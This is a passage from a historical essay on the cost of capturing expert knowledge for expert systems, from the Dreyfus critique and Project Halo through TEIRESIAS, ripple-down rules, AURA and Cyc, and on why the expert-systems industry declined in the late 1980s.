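Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, denied what all the accounts so far allow, that an expert may have rules somewhere, however hard they are to get out. He and his brother Stuart compare the knowledge engineer to Socrates, who in one of Plato's dialogues asks a religious expert called Euthyphro for the rule by which he recognizes piety. Euthyphro can only give examples. Plato explained such failures by saying that experts had once known the principles but had forgotten them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus think Feigenbaum made the same mistake in modern terms. They quote his report that when he suggests to an expert the rule the expert seems to be using, the expert agrees,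 but adds that anyone who has seen enough patients or rocks knows it isn't true after all. Feigenbaum says that at this point knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases".

For the Dreyfuses, special cases are what expertise consists of. They describe learning as a series of stages:

1. A novice driver follows rules that need no experience, such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour. A novice chess player learns a fixed value for each piece.
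2. An advanced beginner also uses things that only experience teaches, such as the sound of a straining engine. Words cannot replace a few good examples here.
3. A competent performer faces more details than anyone can weigh, and copes by choosing a plan that makes some of them matter and others not.
4. A proficient performer sees at once what matters, but still has to work out what to do about it.
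5. An expert sees what to do as well.

Learners thus start with rules and move on to cases. An expert asked by an engineer for rules can state only a beginner's rules, perhaps with some exceptions. The Dreyfuses predict that a program built from these rules will be useful and beat beginners, but will not match the experts who supplied them. Their main example is a checkers program that Arthur Samuel began in 1947 with rules from master players. It once beat a state champion, who then defeated it in six games by mail. After 35 years, Samuel feared he was reaching diminishing returns.

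The prediction failed in narrow tasks. PUFF agreed with an outside physician nearly as often as its own expert did, and MYCIN's decisions compared well with those of the specialists who judged them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves call such programs impressive in their narrow areas. They say these areas are cut off from everyday common sense, which is roughly what Waterman's checklist required. Programs also eventually beat the champions at checkers and chess, although they relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions rather than on rules from masters.

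The Dreyfuses may still be right about psychology, because the soybean experiment found rules that fitted the experts' decisions but did not show that any pathologist used them. But how an expert thinks matters less to a system builder than whether a manageable number of rules can come close enough to the expert's answers. A few hundred rules were enough for PUFF. Most of R1's knowledge dealt with special situations, so it looks more like Feigenbaum's ten thousand special cases. However, R1's later growth is poor evidence for the Dreyfuses, because much of that growth came from new products and new duties.

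### Seventy pages of chemistry

The best measurement of these difficulties came well after the expert-system boom, from the pilot phase of Project Halo. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, started the project to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences. For the pilot, Vulcan paid three professional teams to encode the same 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. SRI International led one team, with help from Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin, and the companies Cycorp and Ontoprise supplied the other two.

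Vulcan chose material that avoided most of the difficulties of capturing expert knowledge. The pages covered calculations with chemical formulas, reactions in water and chemical equilibrium. They contained nearly 100 distinct laws, but required no reasoning under uncertainty or understanding of diagrams. The knowledge was already in print, and chemists agree about it. The pilot therefore largely excluded tacit skill, misleading self-reports and disagreement, leaving the work of encoding the knowledge and the question of who did it.

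The teams had four months and 50 sample questions. Vulcan then locked their systems away and released an exam of 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement test, which American high-school students take for college credit. The systems could not read English, so each team had two weeks to translate the exam by hand into its own formal language. A committee checked the translations and rejected any from which a hypothetical student fluent in both languages could infer something that the English did not provide. Three chemistry professors graded the answers and the explanations that the systems had to give in English.

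| Team | Who encoded the chemistry | Where they started | Multiple-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | engineers with four chemists | sample questions | about 70% |
| Ontoprise | engineers only | textbook | about 70% |
| Cycorp | engineers only | textbook, then questions | a little over 50% |

Over the whole exam, most of the graders gave every system more than 40% for correctness. That is comparable to a 3 on the test's five-point scale, close to the human average of 2.82, and higher than Vulcan had expected. SRI's system scored slightly higher than the others, and according to the UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, all the graders ranked it first even though their standards differed. The graders disagreed more about the explanations than about the answers, which suggests that even in an exact science, experts agree more on what is true than on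 how to explain it.

All three teams' systems were weakest at explanation. Some of the Cycorp system's explanations ran to more than 16 pages, and its graders complained that trivial steps obscured the chemistry. Cycorp also started with the most general knowledge, in a knowledge base about a hundred times the size of the others, but could not show that this had helped.

Each team spent about $10,000 a page, or roughly $700,000, for a total of roughly $2.1 million. The result was a passing grade on part of one introductory course.

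### Why the systems lost points

After the exam, the project's members tried to classify the cause of every lost point. A common problem was faulty modeling, in which an engineer had encoded something incorrect, overlooked an assumption that chemists make, or stated the knowledge at the wrong level of generality. In a later talk, *Knowledge Representation in Practice*, Greaves, who worked for Vulcan, attributed most of the failures to modeling errors that came from the contractors' lack of domain knowledge.

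One question that defeated all three systems illustrates how much a chemist brings to a formula. It asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a very weak acid. The usual shortcut multiplies the acid's equilibrium constant by its concentration and takes the square root:

√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 1 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

The shortcut gives a hydrogen ion concentration that corresponds to a pH of about 7.4. The question asked whether this answer was acceptable and, if not, why. It is not acceptable because a pH above 7 is alkaline, and adding an acid to pure water cannot make it alkaline. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that come from the water itself, which normally makes no difference. Here the water supplies more of them than the phenol does, and including them lowers the pH to about 6.97. A chemist knows when the shortcut stops working, so an engineer who copies the formula correctly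 but leaves out that limit has missed part of what the chemist knows.

The project's members blamed this failure mainly on the systems' inability to reason about their own methods, which more chemistry alone would not have fixed. Other failures had a similar cause. All three systems contained the knowledge needed to tell the 3 in HNO₃ from a 3 written in front of it, but had no procedure for working out how two things differ. The notation was a smaller problem, since all three formal languages could express most of the chemistry.

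SRI's method suggests what the chemists added. The chemists condensed the 70 textbook pages into a 35-page summary of terms and laws, working backward from what a student would have to prove. The engineers then encoded about 150 laws and 65 terms from the summary rather than from the book. The textbook was evidently not enough on its own, although it was written to teach chemistry to beginners. Ontoprise's engineers had to learn the subject from the textbook, and their system covered only about 30% of the sample questions on the first try. A round of corrections raised that to about 70%.

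The comparison does not prove that the chemists made the difference, because SRI also worked from the questions rather than the text and had a library of general concepts to build on. On multiple choice, SRI did no better than Ontoprise, which used no chemists. Cycorp scored low there partly because it tended to give more than one letter as an answer, which earned no credit. SRI's clearest advantages were in the explanations and the open-ended questions, where knowing how chemists talk and think would help most. Still, the other two teams conceded that they would use chemists next time. Vulcan decided that chemists should eventually do the encoding themselves, with little or no help from engineers, and its later system AURA was an attempt to let them do so.

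## What was tried before language models to make acquisition cheaper?

Vulcan's plan to let chemists encode their own subject came late in a long series of attempts to reduce the work of knowledge acquisition. In the mid-1970s researchers began writing programs that took over the engineer's job of questioning the expert. Later they tried planning the work more carefully, deriving rules from examples, and having experts correct a system while it was in use. The Cyc project set out to encode common sense so that later knowledge would be easier to add.

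### Programs that interviewed the expert

Randall Davis, a member of the MYCIN group, wrote a program called TEIRESIAS to take over the programmer's part in correcting MYCIN. Davis (1979) argues in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* that experts find it hard to say what knowledge about patients in general a program needs, but much easier to look at one case the program got wrong, see every rule it used, and say what knowledge was missing.

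In his example, MYCIN has attributed a blood infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert types that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two other bacteria are missing. The correction then proceeds in five steps:

1. TEIRESIAS displays the rule behind the wrong answer. Rule 184 suggests *Pseudomonas* for organisms with certain laboratory signs, but only if the organism's broader category is unknown. The expert answers that MYCIN should have worked out the category, which is Enterobacteriaceae.
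2. TEIRESIAS lists the rules that could have established this category and marks the condition on which each one failed. The expert finds nothing wrong with them, so a rule must be missing.
3. The expert types a new rule in English. If the infection is a primary bacteremia (a kind of blood infection) and the site is normally sterile, there is evidence of 0.8 for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS, which only matches keywords, turns the two conditions into four, including one about catching the infection in hospital. The expert deletes two and corrects the others.
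4. TEIRESIAS compares the rule with existing ones. Most rules about the category that mention the site and the infection also mention where the organism entered the body, so it offers to add that condition. The expert agrees.
5. TEIRESIAS reruns the case. Now that MYCIN can establish the category, Rule 184 no longer applies, and another rule uses the category to find the two missing bacteria.

For the fourth step, TEIRESIAS used summaries it had compiled by counting which conditions usually appeared together. These could reveal an omission that an engineer with little medical knowledge would miss, although a condition that most rules share isn't necessarily right for the new rule.

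The program combined elicitation, encoding and part of the checking. But the example is a demonstration and gives little evidence of how well physicians could use the program. Davis created the error by deleting an existing rule, and the program addresses the expert as "Dr. Davis". He also assumed that the inference engine was sound, that the notation suited the problem, and that the expert understood both well enough to think in those terms. TEIRESIAS could therefore help expand a knowledge base, but someone first had to do the difficult work of naming the field's concepts.

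Repertory grids were meant to help with that first stage. The psychologist George Kelly devised them in the 1950s to study how people see one another, and John Boose at Boeing later built them into ETS, a program that interviewed experts. *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems* (Boose and Gaines, 1989) describes a grid as having objects along one axis and traits along the other. The expert only has to compare things and does not have to state any rules.

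Suppose a plant pathologist names four soybean diseases. The program picks powdery mildew, downy mildew and purple seed stain, and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The pathologist answers that the two mildews damage the leaves. This becomes a trait, and the pathologist rates all four diseases on it, from 1 (leaves damaged) to 5 (leaves normal). Another set of three yields the presence of mildew growth. The columns for the two mildews are now identical, so the program asks what tells them apart, and the answer supplies the last row:

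| Trait, from 1 to 5 | Powdery mildew | Downy mildew | Brown spot | Purple seed stain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves damaged (1) or normal (5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Mildew growth (1) or none (5) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Growth on upper (1) or lower (5) leaf surface | 1 | 5 | n/a | n/a |

The program can generate a rule from the first column: if the leaves are damaged, there is mildew growth, and the growth is on the upper surface, then the disease is powdery mildew. It can also detect that every disease with mildew growth damages the leaves, and prompt the pathologist for exceptions. If there are none, the leaf-damage condition is redundant.

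A grid reduces the work of elicitation and produces rules with almost no extra work, but it only works if the expert can list the possible answers in advance. Boose and Gaines separate such problems from those in which a solution has to be put together from parts, as R1 did when it configured Digital's computers. Those computers had too many possible configurations for anyone to list as the columns of a grid.

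### Modelling the task before collecting rules

Another group of researchers thought that engineers started writing rules too early. The best-known result was KADS, a method that the University of Amsterdam developed with European research funding in the 1980s. Under KADS, the engineer works out what kind of task the expert performs and builds a model of it before writing rules or other code. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) explains that such methods try to save effort by acquiring only the knowledge that one type of problem requires.

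The engineer chooses a general problem-solving method that suits the task. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, described one such method, heuristic classification. The program first turns raw data into broader descriptions, so a low white blood cell count becomes a weakened immune system. It then links this description to a broad class of answers, such as infections that people with weak immunity tend to get. Finally, it narrows the class to a particular organism. The engineer therefore knows to ask which counts are low, what else weakens immunity, and which infections follow. The engineer puts the medical facts in one part of the model, and the reasoning steps and their order in others.

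Such a model should help with maintenance as well as elicitation. A rule in XCON could contain both a fact about a circuit board and an implicit decision about what to do first. Separating them makes it easier to change one without affecting the other. An engineer could also reuse the same method in a different field.

Modelling required more skilled work at the beginning. KADS took about 75 person-years to develop, and each project still needed an engineer who could use it. In *Knowledge maintenance*, Menzies (1999) criticizes a common assumption behind tools for fast acquisition, that flaws in knowledge will be obvious and quick to repair once people express it at a high enough level. Richards objects that people also have to interpret a general model each time they apply it. It is hard to say how much work the modelling saved. Boose and Gaines complained in 1989 that case histories of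 acquisition techniques lacked detail and evaluation.

Some toolmakers built a model of the task into the software, so that experts had to supply only the knowledge its problem-solving method needed. MOLE did this for diagnosis, SALT for design tasks with constraints on the parts, and OPAL for cancer treatment plans. More specialized tools required experts to learn less about knowledge representation, but somebody first had to build a tool for each specialty.

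### Rules derived from examples

If experts' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable, it may be better to derive rules from examples instead. META-DENDRAL did this for mass spectrometry in the 1970s. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and records their masses, and chemists want rules that predict which bonds will break. The program received molecules of known structure along with their spectra. It identified breaks that could explain each peak, searched for molecular surroundings that those breaks shared, and then merged or discarded the resulting rules according to how well they fitted the data. For a family of steroids, it produced 33 fragmentation rules, which its builders published in a chemistry journal.

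Davis puts programs of this type at the autonomous end of the range, since people supply only the data and perhaps a brief description of the field. That description mattered a good deal in META-DENDRAL, where the chemists had to specify which breaks were plausible so that the program wouldn't have too many explanations to choose from.

In mass spectrometry there was no complete set of experts' rules to compare with. The soybean experiment of Michalski and Chilausky provided the comparison. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, describe the program that resulted, PLANT/ds (this Davis is not the author of TEIRESIAS). The researchers chose 41 characteristics that a grower could observe without a microscope, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. They covered 17 diseases and gave the learning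 program a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. Then they ran the pathologists' stated rules and the learned rules on 340 cases:

| Result on 340 cases | Experts' stated rules | Rules from examples |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses suggested | 2.90 | 2.64 |

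An earlier version of the experiment, in 1976, had given 83% for the experts' rules and over 99% for the others.

The gap is 26 percentage points for the first diagnosis, but only 3 points for including the right disease anywhere on the list. The experts' rules nearly always listed the right disease, but often ranked another one above it. This may be partly due to how the researchers turned the experts' knowledge into scores. They divided each disease's symptoms into significant and confirmatory ones, and assumed that the significant ones should make up 80% of the score for every disease.

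One of their worked cases is a plant with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves in August. All three significant signs of powdery mildew are present, and one of the two confirmatory signs:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

Downy mildew grows on the lower surface, so this plant lacks one of its significant signs. But the rule has seven significant conditions with equal weight, and the plant satisfies the other six:

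0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79

The system suggests both diseases because their scores are within 0.2 of each other. The sign that best separates the two mildews counts for only a seventh of the significant part. Better weights might have narrowed the gap in the table without any new information from the pathologists.

The rules learned from examples had a different weakness. The pathologists' description of purple seed stain includes the seeds turning purple. The learned rule does not mention purple, and one of its two alternative conditions requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. That was apparently enough to pick out the disease among the 17 in the study, but the rule could fail if a disease outside the study also damaged the seeds and spared the leaves. A pathologist asked to approve the rule would have little reason to trust it apart from its score.

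This approach, called rule induction, replaced much of the elicitation and encoding with collecting cases. People still had to choose the 41 characteristics and diagnose every training case. Richards notes that experts get tired and become inconsistent when they have to classify large batches of cases. The method also depends on having past cases. When Digital launched a new cabinet or a court changed the rules on compensation, the program needed the new rule before there were any examples to learn it from.

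### Corrections made while the system is in use

Paul Compton and his colleague Jansen invented ripple-down rules after first-hand experience of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, a conventional expert system. From 1984 it added comments to laboratory reports in Sydney to help family doctors interpret them. Menzies recounts that its maintainers always found one more significant change to make. Compton and Jansen also noticed that the experts rarely explained how they had reached a conclusion. The experts looked at a case, gave a conclusion and, if asked, pointed to features that justified it. Compton and Jansen decided that this was the nature of expertise and designed a system that needed only a conclusion and the features that justified it.

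The expert reviews the system's conclusions and corrects a wrong one by adding an exception. Nobody edits or deletes the old rule, at least in the pure form of the method. Richards illustrates it with animals:

1. The first case is a frog, and the expert writes a rule that an animal that croaks is a frog. The system stores the frog's description with the rule, as its "cornerstone case".
2. The next is a leopard. It doesn't croak, so the expert adds a rule for animals that fail the first one: if it has black spots, it is a leopard.
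3. Then comes a toad, which croaks and has black spots. The system applies the first rule and answers that it is a frog.
4. The expert enters "toad" and has to choose a feature that the toad has and the stored frog lacks, such as short back legs.
5. The system attaches an exception to the frog rule: unless the back legs are short, in which case it is a toad.

The rules now look like this:

- If it croaks, it is a frog.
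  - Except that if it has short back legs, it is a toad.
- Otherwise, if it has black spots, it is a leopard.

The exception can affect only animals that croak, so the expert doesn't have to consider leopards while writing it. The stored frog doesn't have short back legs, so the system will still classify it correctly. This deals with the unexpected interactions between rules that made XCON expensive to maintain. Elicitation, encoding, checking and maintenance become a single task, done one case at a time.

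The first system in routine use, PEIRS, interpreted results for the chemical pathology department of St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from about 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a trainee pathologist built its roughly 2,000 rules, adding all but about 200 after the system went into service. Pacific Knowledge Systems, which members of the group then founded, reports that its customers use over 800 knowledge bases. The largest has about 16,000 rules, more than twice as many as XCON had in 1987.

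The company gives a median time of one or two minutes to add a rule. Richards reports an average of about a minute, even in knowledge bases with thousands of rules. In one knowledge base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, the experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. That comes to at most about 100 hours, or two minutes a rule. R1's first versions had taken one to three hours of work per rule.

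Many of these figures come from the company or from people close to it (Compton has a small shareholding), but they are not just impressions. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) uses several years of logs of what the company's users did, and finds that experts kept adding knowledge throughout. It also notes that little data of this kind exists for any acquisition technology.

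The comparison with R1 is still somewhat biased in favor of ripple-down rules. An exception may contain a single condition, while one of R1's rules could have eight. The time recorded for adding a rule also leaves out the time the pathologist has already spent studying the case and seeing what is wrong with the conclusion. The laboratory was paying for that work anyway, because pathologists had to read the results and write comments on them before there was any expert system.

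An expert using this method may choose too broad a feature and have to correct the resulting mistakes later. In the version that allows several conclusions per case, more than one rule can give the same wrong conclusion, and each then needs a correction, although in tests two or three corrections were usually enough. Some researchers tried to reduce repetition by letting rules share concepts that the expert had defined separately, but changing one concept could then affect others, which brought back some of the old maintenance trouble.

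### Scientists who encoded a textbook

Pathologists who use ripple-down rules choose features from an existing list. Users of AURA, a system that SRI International, the University of Texas and Boeing built for Vulcan after the Halo pilot, had to do more. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes how scientists with no background in AI used AURA to turn textbook pages into a knowledge base that could answer new questions.

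A biologist using AURA starts with an electronic copy of the textbook. In a passage stating that all cells contain ribosomes, which make proteins, the biologist underlines the important words. As a starting point, AURA suggests concepts that might match them. The biologist then draws a diagram, with a line labeled "has part" from the cell to the ribosome. AURA translates this into logic: for every cell, there exists a ribosome that is part of it. The biologist can also mark a feature as sufficient for a definition, for example that any cell with a nucleus is a eukaryotic cell. If a question is about a cell with a wall, a nucleus and a large vacuole, AURA can then conclude that the cell is eukaryotic.

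Engineers had prepared much of this in advance by building a library of general concepts, such as attaching and penetrating, and a fixed list of relations, such as "has part". A scientist who needed a new relation had to ask an engineer for it. AURA also filled in some details that scientists tend to leave out, by assuming that two things in a diagram were the same if they appeared to be. The developers found that this assumption was rarely wrong.

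For the main test, nine people, mostly graduate students, received 20 hours of training and spent about 120 hours each encoding part of a biology, chemistry or physics textbook. The developers compared them with three scientists who had worked alongside the AURA team for months. In biology, the newcomers did much worse, but the experienced biologist had spent about 600 hours on the job. The developers therefore ran a small follow-up with more equal times:

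| Who encoded the biology | Hours | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Newly trained biologist | 120 | 21% |
| The same biologist, continuing | 300 | 60% |
| Experienced biologist | 120 | 60% |
| Experienced biologist, original version | about 600 | over 70% |

The newcomer needed two and a half times as long as the experienced biologist to reach the same score. She said the extra hours gave her a much better understanding of AURA and her own knowledge base. Twenty hours of training were enough to start using the software, but evidently not to learn to represent knowledge well. Each row describes only one person, so the exact ratio means little.

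These scores also come from 50 questions that the evaluators had selected to suit AURA's abilities. On the full set of new questions, the experienced biologist's knowledge base scored 47%. A team of three biologists in India scored 75% on the full set, in about as many hours as the three newly trained biologists had spent in total. The team discussed the material and divided it up, and one role was to combine everyone's contributions. But the team had help from two knowledge-engineering professionals, who had trained at SRI to teach the biologists and at first needed constant support from AURA's developers.

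Biology was also the most favorable subject for AURA. Using the experienced chemist's knowledge base, AURA answered only 18% of the full set of new chemistry questions, partly because the chemist had tuned the knowledge base to the practice questions and partly because users could not enter procedures into AURA. In every subject, people had to rephrase the exam questions in simplified English and describe any diagrams by hand.

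The savings were probably still large. The biology selection covered 44 pages, so 300 hours comes to about seven hours a page. Even at $100 an hour, that is $700 a page, compared with roughly $10,000 a page for professional teams in the pilot. But the calculation covers a different subject from the pilot and leaves out what Vulcan spent on the software, the library and the training, which are worth paying for only if many people use them.

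### Cyc and the cost of common sense

AURA's library of general concepts was a small version of an idea that Douglas Lenat had been pursuing since 1984. His project, Cyc, began at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat thought that expert systems failed outside their narrow fields because they lacked knowledge that every adult has and textbooks leave out, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. He proposed to write all of this down by hand in a formal language, a large initial effort that would make every later piece of knowledge easier to add. Domain experts could then take the general knowledge for granted, and eventually the program would have enough knowledge to learn by reading.

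In 1986 Lenat expected Cyc to need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it contained roughly 25 million assertions, a hundred times the number of rules he had expected, but that count exaggerates the achievement because many assertions are simple facts of the kind a database would hold. The usual estimates of the labor range from over 1,000 person-years, about three times what Lenat had planned, to about 2,000, and the usual estimate of the cost is around $200 million.

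Lenat moved the project into a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s. Cycorp sold applications to government agencies and businesses and kept adding to the knowledge base. It also gave away part of Cyc as OpenCyc, which it withdrew in 2017. When Lenat died in 2023, Cyc still could not acquire most of its new knowledge by reading.

In the Halo pilot, Cycorp's broad base of common-sense knowledge did not make chemistry cheaper to add. One exam is not a decisive test, though, and common sense should help less with chemical calculations than with most subjects.

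### When experts could do without an engineer

Boose and Gaines judged in 1989 that interactive tools could greatly reduce the engineer's role as a go-between, but that in most applications the engineer still had to set up the tools, edit the half-finished knowledge base with the expert, check it in use, and train its users.

Ripple-down rules gave experts the most independence. After only a few days of training, pathologists could build and maintain their own knowledge bases. But conditions in the laboratory were unusually favorable. The test results arrived as named values, so nobody had to invent a vocabulary, and the conclusion was a short comment that a pathologist could judge at a glance. New cases came in every day, and a qualified person was already reviewing them.

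Specialists still decided what a case should contain and prepared the data, and the company's staff sometimes wrote a first set of rules for the pathologists to extend. Connecting the software to the laboratory's information system was a major issue in every installation. PEIRS went out of use after four years because the hospital bought a new information system that couldn't send cases to it or receive its comments.

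A written procedure could also serve as a starting point. In *Knowledge Science and Technology*, Gaines (2000) recalls an early experiment in which a researcher encoded an oil company's procedure manual and found that rules with exceptions were the most natural form for it. Gaines saw the same aim in commercial "business rules" software, which let managers state a company's procedures with as little help from programmers as possible, using their own terms, whose meanings the company had already settled.

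The advantage shrank when the answer was complicated. Erudine, a British company, apparently used ripple-down rules to reproduce the behavior of old business software. Its analysts compared cases as the pathologists did, but they sometimes also had to construct very complex outcomes, which may have been a major task in itself. AURA's scientists had a similar problem, because they had to decide how to represent a cell or a chemical reaction before they could correct anything about it.

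Experts could use ripple-down rules by themselves, but the method rarely spread without someone to promote it. In all but one of the industrial applications that its developers knew of, somebody who had worked with the method before had promoted it.

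## How far did the bottleneck cause the decline of expert systems?

Pathologists were still adding rules to their expert systems in the 2000s, long after most companies had lost interest in the technology. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives the usual explanation for that loss of interest. Expert systems were expensive to build and maintain, unreliable at the limits of their knowledge, and unable to learn as the world changed. Investment collapsed once customers understood this. Senator writes that people saw the knowledge-engineering bottleneck as the main obstacle.

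The people who ran the expert systems industry disagree about why it declined. Some of them met in California in 2018 to discuss the question, and the transcript appears in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). Feigenbaum recalled that in 1987 he asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories what message to take back to the United States. The answer was, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Paul Harmon, who had edited a newsletter about the industry, thought there had never been enough demand. Others blamed bad managers, difficult tools, government money, or the computing departments of large companies.

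### Promises and public money

Around 1984 Hayes-Roth, in *Knowledge-Based Expert Systems*, predicted steady, rapid growth until the end of the century. He worked for Teknowledge, a company Feigenbaum had helped to found. He admitted that an expert system looked "narrow, shallow and brittle" next to a human expert, but estimated that the engineering time needed for each rule had halved about every two years since 1970, thanks to better tools and more practice. If that had continued, a rule would have taken an eighth as much work by 1990, and the bottleneck would have mattered much less. At Digital, however, the work was getting harder because XCON kept growing.

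The industry was still tiny. By Hayes-Roth's count, American organizations were deploying about 15 expert systems and maintaining 10, and the country had fewer than 200 trained knowledge engineers. A year later, according to estimates that Senator cites, annual investment had reached about $1 billion. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, recalls a forecast that the market would reach $4 billion. It reached about a tenth of that, which might have counted as a success if the forecast had been lower.

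At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the John McDermott who built R1) warned that excessive expectations could end in disaster. In his worst case, self-driving vehicles would fail within five years, Japan would give up its big computing project, the startups would go under, and researchers would rename their work to get it funded. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts the warning in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, and thinks that events by the end of the decade had closely matched that worst case.

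Governments had paid for much of the boom. Feigenbaum led a campaign warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in television manufacturing. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which Hayes-Roth put at $500 million over five years. Brad Allen of Inference, a maker of expert-system software, told the 2018 meeting that federal money had given companies like his a false picture of demand. Inference was taking in $1 million a month almost as soon as its product shipped. But the buyers were early adopters, and many decided after trying the software that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

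DARPA's retreat from AI, one part of the collapse, had little to do with knowledge acquisition. At the end of 1987 DARPA dropped the initiative's main project, a self-driving vehicle, and in 1988 the initiative cancelled new spending on AI. Haigh attributes the retreat to budget cuts as well as disappointing results, and adds that DARPA's leaders had come to prefer high-performance numerical computing. A self-driving vehicle also has to recognize the road, and interviewing experts could not have given it good enough vision.

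### The hardware market failed first

Many early commercial expert systems ran on expensive workstations designed for Lisp, sold by companies such as Symbolics and Texas Instruments. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo had many more customers and soon did the same job for far less money. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. Customers could still use expert systems without Lisp machines. IntelliCorp, for instance, converted its main tool to run on ordinary personal computers.

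Several software companies also went out of business in 1987 and 1988. But Harmon's newsletter, in Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), reported that the market was in its best shape for three years. These are its estimates of American sales of tools for building expert systems, leaving out the cheapest ones, which went largely to schools and hobbyists:

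| Type of tool | Copies sold in 1988 | Copies sold in 1989 | Earlier forecast for 1989 | Income, 1988 to 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For PCs and workstations | 3,500 | 4,500 | 7,000 | $23.5 million to $30 million |
| For mainframes | 175 | 237 | 400 | $11 million to $22 million |

Income rose by about half in a year, although sales fell far short of the forecast. These figures are rough, since the newsletter pieced them together from vendors and customers and called its method "less than scientific". Companies increasingly wanted tools that worked with the mainframes they already owned.

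The newsletter also estimated that several hundred medium-sized and large expert systems were in use, along with several thousand small ones. Searches of the published literature found fewer. Mingers and Adlam (1989) found few reports of systems actually in use. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 in use, almost all in papers published since 1986. Literature searches miss systems that companies don't disclose, so the true number is uncertain. Still, customers seem to have been putting more expert systems into use while many of the vendors were failing.

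The difficulty of acquiring knowledge, the usual explanation for the decline, can't by itself explain why the vendors failed in 1987, because knowledge was just as hard to get in 1970 and in 1984. Maintenance might have had a delayed effect, since a system that looked cheap in 1983 could have become a burden four years later. But the separate problems of the Lisp machines and the government programs fit the timing better.

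### Was elicitation really so hard?

Alex d'Agapeyeff thought that researchers had exaggerated the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. His British company, Expertech, sold software for building expert systems on personal computers, and by 1989 the company and its customers had built about 2,000 knowledge bases with it. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, he wrote that elicitation could be fairly simple, difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. Most businesses needed what he called know-how, the rules of thumb that people learn by doing a job. He thought people held these rules in a form they could readily put into words, because they had always passed them on by talking.

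D'Agapeyeff agreed that experts couldn't produce know-how on demand. His answer was to keep prompting them with a draft program's mistakes, much as the Stanford group had done. The group had found this slow, but in his experience the rules "pour out", and a confident expert with the right prompting would exhaust any knowledge engineer.

D'Agapeyeff thought it very important to choose the right expert. Managers tended to suggest an authority from head office, who might not know the tricks that people used on the job. At Britain's National Coal Board, for example, experienced miners went to extreme lengths to keep dirt out of control units when diagnosing a fault, because opening a unit could mean taking a whole coal cutter out of the mine for cleaning. He also thought the expert had to be a volunteer, and that a project would very probably fail if a manager had simply ordered someone to take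 part.

In an early trial, Expertech persuaded 18 general practitioners to spend a weekend recording how they diagnosed four routine but nontrivial medical conditions. By the end, the doctors had concluded that they could agree on draft knowledge bases once they were looking at explicit rules. System builders usually relied on a single expert, but d'Agapeyeff found that experts often enjoyed reviewing a colleague's draft together, and that their discussions improved it. The doctors' drafts were far from complete, and he reports no test of them on patients.

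His largest example was an expert system that branches of OKO, a Finnish bank, used to help them decide on loans to farmers. Two other Finnish banks then introduced systems across their own branches. OKO's system had about 3,000 rules, roughly half as many as XCON, divided among 25 linked knowledge bases. Each knowledge base had 120 rules on average, about twice as many as the first version of PUFF. This division probably made the work more manageable, but d'Agapeyeff doesn't say how long the rules took to write or how often the bank had to change them.

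Other applications were smaller but widely used. BP sent a program for diagnosing faults in burners to its 30 refineries, and an insurance company installed a program at 400 sites to help its agents comply with a new financial law. Many of d'Agapeyeff's customers wanted help with regulations, where part of the knowledge was already in print.

The evidence for this is mainly anecdotal, as d'Agapeyeff acknowledges. He explains that British companies rarely published such work because they didn't want to alert competitors. That is plausible, but it means outsiders can't check his claims. He also had a commercial interest in persuading people that elicitation was easy, since his company sold the software. Some of the 2,000 knowledge bases were unfinished.

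One of d'Agapeyeff's stories illustrates the problem he was playing down. Near the end of a project, a knowledge engineer heard somebody mention "blue widgets", which nobody had brought up before. d'Agapeyeff acknowledged that making a knowledge base complete enough for its purpose and polishing it for its users were each substantial jobs.

Other practitioners still found acquisition to be the bottleneck, according to *Implementation and Use of Expert Systems in Organizations* (Byrd, 1992), a survey of knowledge engineers at private organizations. The kind of system may account for some of the disagreement. In a survey of British business, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins described the systems then in operation as relatively simple. *The problem of knowledge elicitation*, the editorial that introduced d'Agapeyeff's article, complained that an army of researchers was working on elicitation while nobody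 knew how far industry was using their results.

### Experts who built their own systems

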